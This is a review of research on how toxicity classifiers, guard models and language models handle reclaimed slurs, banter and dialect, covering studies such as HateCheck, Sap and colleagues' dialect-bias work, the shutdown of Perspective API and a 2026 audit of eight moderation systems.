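*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) comes closer to the right experiment. It gave models identical jokes told between friends, by a boss to a subordinate, and by a subordinate to a boss. However, one of its scales for rating the replies runs from uncritical agreement at the bottom to rejecting the joke and educating the speaker at the top. A friend who laughs at a tease would score lower on this scale than one who lectures the speaker. A better test of banter would keep the insult the same, vary the relationship,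 and have models judge whether the target would take offence.

### Relationships in a script and in a post

A television script contains much that a social media post leaves out, such as the speaker's rank, old rivalries and who is listening. This information seems to explain little of the models' success with mock politeness. Adding the full scene to the dialogue raised Gemma 4's accuracy by only 3.7 points and the trained Qwen model's by 6.5, and it lowered the untrained model's by 3.3. Removing the character descriptions made almost no difference.

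The models may already have known the drama. Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model, fell from 67.9% to 58.2% when Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names, which suggests it relied partly on recognising them. The dialogue by itself may also reveal enough about the relationships. Either way, the experiment can't show how much it helps to know the relationship between two strangers on a website.

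Context made a much larger difference in Hong and colleagues' test, where average accuracy fell from 68.7% to 29.6% when models received only the comment. They chose comments that depend on context, so the drop would be smaller for an ordinary sample.

Sometimes the missing fact is the speaker's private opinion. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) reports a test in which a language model classified 135 pieces of feedback on performances such as recitals. The feedback came from a dataset by Zhao and Hawkins (*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, 2025). The model recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect criticisms. One it missed was "It was interesting", from someone who had privately rated the performance 0 out of 3. The annotators knew the rating and the model didn't, so this error shows little about how well the model understands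 politeness.

The target's reply may show whether an insult was friendly banter, although people sometimes laugh to hide that they are hurt. A moderator who reviews a reported exchange can read that reply, but it does not exist yet when a filter checks the message before anyone else reads it.

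## What toxicity classifiers learned, and why they failed

A filter that checks messages before anyone replies often has only their text to judge by. For years that filter was usually a toxicity classifier. Researchers who tested these classifiers between about 2018 and 2021 found that they flagged many harmless comments because of a single word. The results show in detail how a model can learn the wrong lesson from labelled examples, though they don't describe today's language models, which are far more capable.

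### How a word gets its weight

The failure usually goes like this:

1. Annotators label comments without knowing who wrote them or to whom.
2. In those comments, a slur or the name of a group appears mostly in abuse, or in text that the annotators take for abuse.
3. Training gives the word itself a large weight, because its presence predicts the label.
4. The classifier then flags harmless comments that contain the word.

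Some invented counts make the third step concrete. Suppose annotators have labelled 10,000 comments.

| Comments | Labelled toxic | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Containing the slur | 90 | 10 |
| Containing "missed you" | 2 | 54 |

Before the classifier processes any words, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 9. The slur occurs in 9% of the toxic comments and about 0.11% of the harmless ones, which makes it 81 times as common in toxic comments. "Missed you" is a third as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. A simple classifier that treats each expression as separate evidence multiplies these figures. For "Yo, my n-word, missed you" it gets 1/9 × 81 × 1/3 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1 that the greeting is toxic, which is a probability of 75%. A platform that removes everything above 50% would remove it.

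A neural network can consider words together, so it could learn that the slur is usually friendly next to "missed you". But it would gain very little, because flagging every comment that contains the slur causes only 10 mistakes in 10,000.

The labels may also be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 100 comments with the slur were actually friendly, and annotators who couldn't see the author mistook 30 of them for abuse. With correct labels, the slur would appear in 60 toxic comments and 40 harmless ones. The odds for the greeting would fall to about 1 to 2, and the classifier would not flag it. So a heavy weight can come from a shortage of friendly examples or from mislabelled ones. More data of the same kind would help with the shortage, but it would contain the same labelling mistakes.

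### Identity terms

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2018) found the shortage in their own data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, they trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions of such classifiers gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. "Feminist" was no more common in toxic comments than in others.

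Dixon and colleagues knew that their type of network could take account of surrounding words. They argue that its training data contained too few harmless uses of "gay" for it to make mistakes it could learn from. They tested this by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, to balance the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead.

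They then tested the models on 77,000 sentences made by filling templates such as "I am a ___" and "I hate all ___" with different identity terms. For each term, they measured how far its false-alarm rate was from the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by about 29% with the balanced data and rose slightly with the random passages. On ordinary comments, the models remained about equally good at ranking toxic text above harmless text.

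All the models had the same design, so the partial improvement must have come from the added examples. The method suits "gay" better than it suits slurs, because an encyclopedia has plenty of neutral sentences about gay people but hardly any in which friends greet each other with the n-word.

### Dialect and the missing author

Two collections of tweets recur in the research on dialect. Thomas Davidson and colleagues published one in 2017, with 24,783 tweets that paid online workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published the other in 2018, with about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. They are called the Davidson tweets and the Founta tweets below.

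*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. In the Davidson tweets, this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. A classifier trained on those tweets flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in English typical of White users. A classifier trained on the Founta tweets wrongly flagged 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in English typical of White users.

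These figures use the annotators' labels as the correct answers, so they leave out any harmless tweets that the annotators called offensive. To find out how much the labels depended on what annotators knew, Sap and colleagues had five workers label each of 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

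| What annotators were told | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the text | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only the information about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them. A classifier trained on labels from people who saw only the text therefore learns some judgments that similar people would not make if they knew a little more.

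The trial can't show which labels were right. About three-quarters of the workers who reported their race were White, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Nearly a third still thought the tweets could offend someone after learning the author's likely race. This is perhaps unsurprising, since almost any coarse remark could offend someone.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained the same simple kind of classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets from two groups of users, one whose vocabulary was typical of Black Americans and one whose vocabulary was typical of White Americans. In almost every comparison, the classifiers put tweets from the first group in an abusive category more often.

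Among tweets containing the n-word with the "-a" ending, the classifier trained on the Founta tweets labeled 91.2% as hate speech when the author's vocabulary was typical of Black users and 93.0% when it was typical of White users. But the word appeared in about 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second's, so flagging it at nearly the same rate for both groups would flag about 2% of all the first group's tweets and 0.14% of the second's.

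Classifiers trained on other data labelled tweets with the n-word very differently. Two of the collections contained hardly any tweets with the word, and most of their examples of racism were about Muslims. Classifiers trained on them labelled only about 1% of the tweets with the n-word as racist, so they would also miss real attacks. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets labelled 57.8% of the first group's tweets with the word as hate speech, and 64.5% of the second group's. The annotators of that collection had instructions to judge the whole tweet, however offensive a particular word was, and could choose "offensive" as a milder label. The classifier seems to have learned a little of the difference between the groups from the surrounding words.

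Davidson and colleagues trace part of the problem to how researchers find tweets to label. Because abuse is rare, researchers search for words from lists of hateful terms. If a community uses some of those words casually, the search collects many of its ordinary tweets, which annotators then judge without context. Choosing annotators with more expertise didn't reliably help. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled one of the collections, yet the classifier trained on it classified tweets typical of Black users as sexist almost twice as often as the other tweets.

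Nobody had checked the labels of the tweets in this comparison, so real differences in what the two groups wrote could explain part of the gap. Vocabulary is also an imperfect guide to race. Sap and colleagues partly avoided the second problem by using tweets from people who had stated their race. On those tweets, the classifier trained on the Davidson data rated Black authors' tweets offensive about 1.5 times as often as White authors'.

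### Drag queens and white nationalists

Drag performers' mock insults are hard to judge for a classifier that gives words fixed weights. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) scored tweets by well-known American drag queens with Perspective API and found that many of their accounts had higher toxicity levels than the accounts of white nationalists.

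Perspective API's toxicity score was meant to predict whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, and a white nationalist who writes politely may well score low on that. So the comparison doesn't mean that the API rated drag queens as more hateful. But a platform that used the score to find hateful accounts would have flagged some drag queens ahead of some white nationalists.

### Reclaimed slurs and ordinary swearing

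*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test that separates these errors by type. It has 3,728 short English sentences in 29 categories, each covering one way of being hateful or harmless. The researchers chose the categories partly from interviews with staff of organisations that monitor online hate. The sentences include a reclaimed slur ("I'm the freshest n-word in the room") and harmless swearing in complaints about everyday life. *HateCheck* defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one.

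They tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, one of which they trained on the Davidson tweets and the other on the Founta tweets. The others were Perspective API, using its score for attacks on identity, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system classified correctly.

| System | Reclaimed slurs | Harmless swearing | Hateful swearing |
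|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 39.5 | 99.0 | 82.9 |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 33.3 | 100.0 | 72.9 |
| Perspective API | 28.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| SiftNinja | 18.5 | 100.0 | 1.4 |

SiftNinja's perfect score on harmless swearing means little, because it also let almost all hateful swearing pass. The other three classifiers usually distinguished harmless from hateful swearing, but they flagged most reclaimed slurs, most sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and nearly all sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die".

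The classifiers failed to learn something that was in the text, so missing facts about the speaker don't explain these errors. Röttger and colleagues kept only sentences whose label was clear from the text, and the five annotators who judged each one agreed almost perfectly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.93. People could tell from the words alone that these uses of slurs were harmless.

Still, the classifiers' success with swearing is a reason to think they could have learned to recognize friendly slurs, because a classifier that treated every rude word as hateful would have failed on swearing too. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the worse results on slurs partly to the scarcity of friendly slurs in training data, and Röttger and colleagues also expect that more examples would help.

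The two BERT models support the explanation, since they had the same design and differed only in their training data. The one trained on the Davidson tweets correctly passed 17 of the 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, while the one trained on the Founta tweets passed none. But the Davidson model flagged all 15 harmless uses of "queer", and the Founta model passed 11 of them. Both did well on the b-word.

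However, a model may classify 17 friendly uses of the n-word correctly without understanding them. Annotators had often labelled Davidson tweets containing that word as merely offensive, which Röttger and colleagues counted as not hateful. The model may have learned only that this spelling isn't a sign of hate speech, in which case it would also label a hostile use as not hateful.

The success with swearing may also come from a shortcut. The hateful sentences in that test name a protected group ("These ___ should shut up", with a swear word added), while the harmless ones, such as a complaint about forgotten keys, don't. A classifier could get nearly all of them right by checking whether a group is named. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets probably did something like this, because it also flagged about four in five neutral statements like "We are a group of ___". Perspective API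 correctly left 84% of those unflagged, so it had apparently learned more than the shortcut.

All this evidence concerns English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the test to ten other languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

### Attempts at repair

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tried to remove such biases from a classifier without collecting new labels. They merged the "hateful" and "abusive" categories of the Founta tweets into one, "toxic", and then trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the tweets.

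The merger alone changed how a classifier treated swearing. When the task was to detect hate, a BERT model trained on these tweets flagged none of the harmless swearing in HateCheck. RoBERTa, which had to detect toxicity instead, flagged 65% of the tweets that contained swear words but that annotators had considered harmless. The two tests used different sentences, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that what a classifier learns about a rude word depends heavily on whether its annotators were looking for hatred or for rudeness.

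One repair method trains two models together. A simple helper makes predictions from only the suspicious words, such as slurs and swear words. This pushes the main model to learn more from the rest of the text, and the researchers discard the helper after training. When the method covered the full list of suspicious words, it reduced false alarms on swearing from 65% to 45%, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 90.4%. Another method removes training examples that are too easy to classify, on the theory that a single word is often enough to classify them. It preserved accuracy but made little difference to false alarms on swearing.

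Neither method did much to stop classifiers from flagging harmless uses of slurs. Zhou and colleagues grouped slurs, including reclaimed ones, with outdated and objectifying names for minorities. The classifiers flagged between 71% and 86% of the harmless tweets containing these words, whatever the method. These percentages change in steps of one-fourteenth, which suggests that only about 14 of the 553 test tweets in this category were labeled harmless. If so, the best and worst results differ by only two mistakes, 10 versus 12.

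Those 14 tweets are also a real example of the imbalance in the invented counts. A system that flagged all 553 tweets would have an F1 of about 0.987, and the unrepaired classifier's was 0.988. The classifier was nearly perfect on slurs by the usual measure, but it did hardly better than a list of forbidden words would have.

Changing the labels worked better than changing the training method, at least for dialect. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to rewrite tweets from African American English into the English typical of White users. If annotators had called the original toxic but a classifier rated the rewrite harmless, the researchers changed the original's label to harmless. They relabeled 954 of 8,260 tweets this way. When they checked 50 of the changes by hand, they agreed with 84% on average.

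A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, compared with 16.8% before the relabeling and 13.7% for the best other method. On tweets by people who had stated their race, the gap between Black and White authors narrowed from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English.

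The method also assumes that the rewritten tweet deserves the same label as the original. In one example, GPT-3 turned "That n-word needs anger management" into a sentence about "that guy". This is a fair paraphrase if the writer is Black and using the word casually, but if the writer is a racist, it removes what makes the tweet toxic. Rewriting can therefore correct labels for a dialect only by assuming that the writer belongs to the community, which the text may not establish.

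### When classifiers filtered language models

Developers also used toxicity classifiers to select training text for language models. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied the effects in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained small language models on web text after removing every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. In other experiments, they filtered a model's output or steered it away from text that a classifier would flag.

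All of these methods made the models' writing less toxic, according to both Perspective API and human raters. But the stronger the filtering, the less the raters agreed with Perspective API about the texts it still scored as highly toxic, and after the strongest measures they found most of those texts harmless. Of the flagged texts from the model trained with the strictest threshold, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The filtering had removed much of the real abuse, so a larger share of the remaining high scores were the classifier's mistakes.

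Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. The decline was larger for passages about actresses than for those about actors, and for tweets in African American English than for those in the English typical of White users. African American English was already rare before filtering, at about 0.07% of the documents.

A language model has to learn from examples when a slur is friendly, so a filter that mistakes greetings for abuse removes some of the most useful examples. In a related test, Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity detector on the internal states of their models. Its F1 fell from 0.78 with the ordinary model to 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one, so a model trained on less abuse is apparently a slightly worse basis for recognising it. They didn't test reclaimed slurs separately, so the size of the effect on those is unknown.

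Human ratings also differed from Perspective API's scores on dialect. When the most strictly filtered model continued tweets in African American English, Perspective API was more likely to flag at least one of its continuations as toxic than when it continued other tweets. People found about the same low level of toxicity in both. The raters hadn't received the information about dialect and race that Sap and colleagues recommend, but Welbl and colleagues thought this mattered less for machine-written text. They argue that a language model has no group membership, so it isn't safe for one to produce reclaimed slurs, even though members of the group may use them. They accept that this rule would be wrong for some applications. Since the rule covers only what a model writes, it doesn't justify removing friendly uses of these words from training data.

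### The end of Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and isn't helping users move to a replacement.

The closure affects a large body of research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service. In 83 of them, researchers compared it with other systems. In 50 they used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, in 29 to filter training data and in 61 to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day.

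Hartmann and colleagues object most strongly to using one classifier at several stages. Researchers used Perspective API to label training data, to filter the text language models were trained on, and then to grade the resulting models. Suppose it wrongly flags a friendly greeting. The filter removes similar greetings from the training data, so the new model rarely produces them. Perspective API then gives the model a good score for avoiding them. No one learns that the greeting was harmless unless people read the text themselves, as Welbl's raters did.

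Jigsaw also retrained the service without announcing every change, so scores from different years weren't comparable. When other researchers rescored a popular set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a widely used ranking. A new model could therefore look safer than an old one only because researchers had scored it later.

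Outsiders could measure the service's biases but not explain them, because Jigsaw didn't publish who the annotators were or exactly which texts they had labelled. When the service over-flagged African American English, outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of annotators, their instructions or a shortage of harmless examples, each of which would need a different remedy. The service was also uneven across languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

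Hartmann and colleagues admit that Perspective API's failures are well documented partly because Jigsaw was unusually open. Jigsaw published some of its own evidence of bias, including the study by Dixon and colleagues, and ran a public competition to reduce that bias. Its competitors may have been worse. In one comparison on real tweets, Perspective API detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than academic models. The argument about circular use rests on a review of how researchers used the service, and nobody has measured how much the errors grew from one stage to the next.

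They want a successor to accept information about who is speaking, who is being addressed and what came before, and to report when that information is missing. They also want its scores to reflect how much annotators agree. The existing alternatives don't meet all these requirements. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, learned from data Jigsaw released, and its documentation warns that it rates swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. A guard model's verdict depends on whoever writes the policy.

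Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Other researchers can use these scores to check old results and compare new classifiers with Perspective, but not to find out how it would have scored a sentence outside the archive, such as a greeting with one word changed.

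## How well language models tell hostile from harmless slurs

With Perspective API closing, platforms are turning to guard models and general-purpose language models. In November 2026, Chance and Chang published an audit of how well such models recognise reclaimed slurs. The models' agreement with members of the communities concerned was close to chance. However, the models dated from about 2024, and the labels used to judge them are open to dispute. Newer models do much better on simpler sentences, although reclaimed slurs still cause a large share of their false alarms.

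### An audit of eight systems

The audit used 300 English posts that Chance and colleagues had collected, 100 for each of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. About half came from Twitter, and most of the others came from DynaHate, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur expressed pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, assuming that the author was also a member. Chance and Chang labeled both kinds of reclamation "reclaimed" and treated "neither" as "derogatory". They took the majority's answer as correct, which made about 59% of the posts reclaimed.

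Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and a small open model they call WildChat. They asked each general-purpose model whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and why. Most of the moderation systems can't answer that question, so the researchers translated those systems' usual verdicts into answers. They did the same for Perspective API, which they included for comparison.

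| System | What it returns | Verdict that counts as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | Safe or unsafe, with a type of hazard | Unsafe |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Probability that the text violates a policy | Above 0.5 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful | Harmful |
| Perspective API | Score for attacks on identity | Above 0.7 |

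The paper describes the fourth moderation system, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, as returning scores for categories such as hate and harassment. But it also reports labels and written reasons from the system, and doesn't make clear how they were produced.

### Agreement with the community

For all three slurs together, Cohen's kappa between each system and the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, almost every kappa was negative, and the highest was Llama 3's, at 0.04. With only 100 posts per slur, random variation can move kappa by about 0.1 in either direction, so a slightly negative value is hardly different from zero.

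The accuracy results are similar. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request, along with all but about a dozen of the derogatory ones. The audit's F1 measures how well a system finds reclaimed posts, so WildGuard's was 0. Its accuracy was 37%, lower than the 41% it would have reached by flagging everything.

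LlamaGuard 3's hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for characteristics such as race, which, read literally, excludes a friendly greeting. Even so, LlamaGuard flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. It assigned much the same categories to posts that annotators considered reclaimed as to those they considered derogatory. Omni-Moderation often gave high hate and harassment scores to reclaimed posts, but it also gave hate scores near zero to many derogatory posts with the b-word.

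Chance and Chang found that general-purpose models did not consistently do better than systems built for moderation. Of the moderation systems, ShieldGemma had a higher F1 than Gemma 2, and LlamaGuard 3 was ahead of Llama 3 by only 0.01, while Omni-Moderation was slightly behind GPT-4o. Chance and Chang had expected the general-purpose models to do better, since specialised training might make a model less sensitive to context.

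The differences between slurs are more consistent. Chance and Chang point out that people in dominant groups widely use the reclaimed b-word, so models may have learned from more examples of it. The models' written reasons fit this explanation. When models called the f-word reclaimed, they often mentioned LGBTQ people without prompting, while for the n-word they usually wrote about "communities" and "empowerment" without naming Black people. But a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it reached its answer, and the audit didn't examine the models' training data.

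### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang then gave the models a longer prompt that defined a reclaimed slur as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and a derogatory one as disparaging. They also noted in the prompt that members of a group can derogate one another. They ran LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard only once because a prompt can't change those models' criteria.

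F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. When the definitions changed Gemma 2's answer, the new answer was right more than half the time for each slur. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so even random changes from "derogatory" to "reclaimed" would mostly be right.

F1 can rise without any improvement in judgment, as ShieldGemma's results show. ShieldGemma's prompt is a policy, and when Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. On average, the estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, so becoming more lenient raised its F1 whether or not it could distinguish the two uses. A program that let posts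 through at random would have an F1 of about 0.45 if it let 36% through, about 0.64 if it let 70% through, and 0.74 if it let them all through.

The results for individual slurs make it doubtful that the new policy helped ShieldGemma distinguish reclaimed posts from derogatory ones, even though the probability fell more for reclaimed posts overall. For the n-word, it fell by almost the same amount for reclaimed posts (0.15) as for derogatory ones (0.13). For the b-word, it fell less for reclaimed posts (0.02) than for derogatory ones (0.05). A platform that adopted this wording would remove fewer friendly posts but also leave up more attacks.

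Definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became prominent. "Reclamatory", which had never been prominent before, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Once given definitions, the models tended to state that a post did or didn't meet them, whereas before they had pointed to features of the post such as emoji, hashtags and playful language.

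The models also had to classify how each post used the slur, with eight options such as quotation, sarcasm and counterspeech. Defining the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%, but lowered WildChat's from 28% to 5%. WildChat scored well below the 12.5% expected from random guessing because it chose the same three options for almost every post.

### Problems with the labels and the comparison

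The audit's reference labels are majority votes among annotators who barely agreed. If three of five annotators call a post reclaimed, a different five might easily decide the other way. Even a model that understood these communities perfectly couldn't match such labels every time, so part of the low agreement between models and labels comes from disagreement within the communities. That disagreement doesn't explain WildGuard's result, because WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, including any on which the annotators were unanimous.

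Treating "neither" as "derogatory" is a more basic problem. A slur can be neither reclaimed nor derogatory, for example when someone quotes it, and some of the posts used the words literally, to refer to dogs or cigarettes. An annotator who followed the instructions would label these posts "neither", and a model that correctly classified them as not derogatory would be marked wrong.

The annotators also assumed that a post's author was in-group, but the short prompt told the models nothing about the author. A model that reasonably allowed for a hostile stranger could therefore misjudge a post that it would have judged correctly with the annotators' information. Only the longer prompt told the models to assume an in-group author, but it also included definitions, so the audit can't show which of the two caused the improvement.

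Several of the systems were built for other purposes. WildGuard classifies users' requests to chatbots, and the posts weren't requests. ShieldGemma may have flagged some posts because it has a rule against racial slurs, not because it misread them. Chance and Chang accept that their results don't show these systems failing at their intended tasks, but they argue that it's worth knowing how such systems perform on social media because platforms increasingly reuse them there.

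The audit found that several systems a platform might have installed handled reclaimed slurs badly. But the general-purpose models it tested are now old, and three were small even when new, so the results don't show that language models in general can't learn to tell hostile uses of slurs from harmless ones.

### Newer models on clearer sentences

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four Chinese models on HateCheck, the collection of short sentences in which older classifiers had flagged most reclaimed slurs. The models were the versions of DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash available in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%.

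Reclaimed slurs still caused many of the remaining false alarms. GLM flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, and 8 of them contained reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has 19 harmless sentences with a reclaimed n-word, so GLM apparently flagged about two in five of them, despite an overall score of 96.5%. False alarms on sentences about gay people also came largely from reclaimed slurs and from words that only look like slurs.

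HateCheck is much easier than the posts in the audit because its sentences are clear without context. They have also been public since 2021, so the models' training data may include them. A model with a high score can judge clear examples but may still misjudge ambiguous posts between strangers.

The models also treat groups unevenly, which the overall scores don't show. HateCheck repeats 421 sentences for seven groups, changing only the group's name. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 interpreted "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech.

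Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gaps only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and these reductions could be due to chance. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and after it was added, Hy4 stopped flagging 13 hateful sentences about them that it had flagged before. Its responses gave this omission as the reason.

Some apparent mistakes reflect a different standard from HateCheck's. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck's definition of hate speech excludes such abuse, but the models apparently classify it as hate speech.

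No one seems to have run a similar test on the strongest Claude, GPT or Gemini models of late 2026, either with HateCheck or with reclaimed slurs in real posts. The results for GPT-4o and the four Chinese models don't show how well these models would do.

### Learning which words friends use

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in early 2026 that comes closer to real use but covers only words related to LGBTQ people. The organisers collected 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English. Five native speakers judged whether each post used the relevant word in a reclaimed way. Nineteen teams then trained or prompted models to predict the majority's answer. Each score below is the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for the rest. The baseline is a small language model that the organisers trained on the same data.

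| Language | Best score | Baseline | Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| English | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The winning English system scored 0.64 using Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, with information about reclaimed terms in its prompt. That is a modest result, because only 147 of the 1,711 English posts were labeled reclaimed, and a program that never answered "reclaimed" would score about 0.48. However, the annotators barely agreed about the English posts, and some labels look doubtful. In one post labeled reclaimed, the author says they use a slur for transgender people only when talking about car repairs.

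The Italian score may be weaker evidence than it looks that models can learn the distinction from examples, because much of the success may come from vocabulary. In the Italian test posts, "trans" was reclaimed 5 times and not reclaimed 451 times. One slur for gay men was always reclaimed when spelled with two letters swapped. A model could get most of these right by learning which word goes with which label. The organisers had also searched for posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which makes reclaimed uses easier to recognise. Many of the posts labelled not reclaimed weren't hostile, since "trans" is normally a neutral description.

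Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, came second in Italian with a model that only counts words and short sequences of letters. It scored 0.896 against the winner's 0.898, so a trained model can do well without learning anything as complex as the speaker's attitude. They also had two small Qwen models classify 218 posts without training on the task. The smaller one called 216 of the posts reclaimed and scored 0.17, which shows that an untrained model doesn't always err towards calling slurs hostile. The larger one, which also received the posters' biographies, scored 0.43.

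The competition therefore gives only limited support to the view that models can learn from enough examples. A word counter would help little with the n-word in the greeting between two friends, because the same spelling appears in both friendly and hostile posts. To test the view properly, researchers would need posts in which each slur is always spelled the same way and is reclaimed about half the time.

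### Teaching the difference between use and mention

Models have had more success with slurs and other hateful language that a speaker quotes in order to object to it. In their 2024 experiments, Gligorić and colleagues tested models on hateful statements paired with replies written by experts. One reply, for example, traces the charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes. Most of the replies repeat a hostile claim rather than a slur. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the best model they tested was GPT-4.

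The researchers first asked models whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies for uses and 4.4% of the hateful statements for mentions. GPT-3.5 mistook 6.8% of the replies for uses and 20% of the hateful statements for mentions. The researchers then asked whether the texts were hate speech. GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. Perspective API's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies and missed 36.7% of the hateful statements.

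Across tests of hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken a mention for a use, but only 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Confusing use with mention may have caused the false alarms, although some texts may have been harder both to recognise as mentions and to judge as acceptable.

GPT-4 also flagged replies with quotation marks more often than those without (28.6% against 7.2%), although human readers find a slur milder inside quotation marks. The 28.6% figure seems to come from only about seven texts, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use quotation marks for especially harsh language, so the words rather than the quotation marks may explain the higher rate.

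They then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction through its prompt.

| What the prompt added | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.89% | 80.00% |
| An instruction to separate use from mention | 5.41% | 79.81% |
| Worked examples | 5.02% | 79.81% |
| Instruction, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% |

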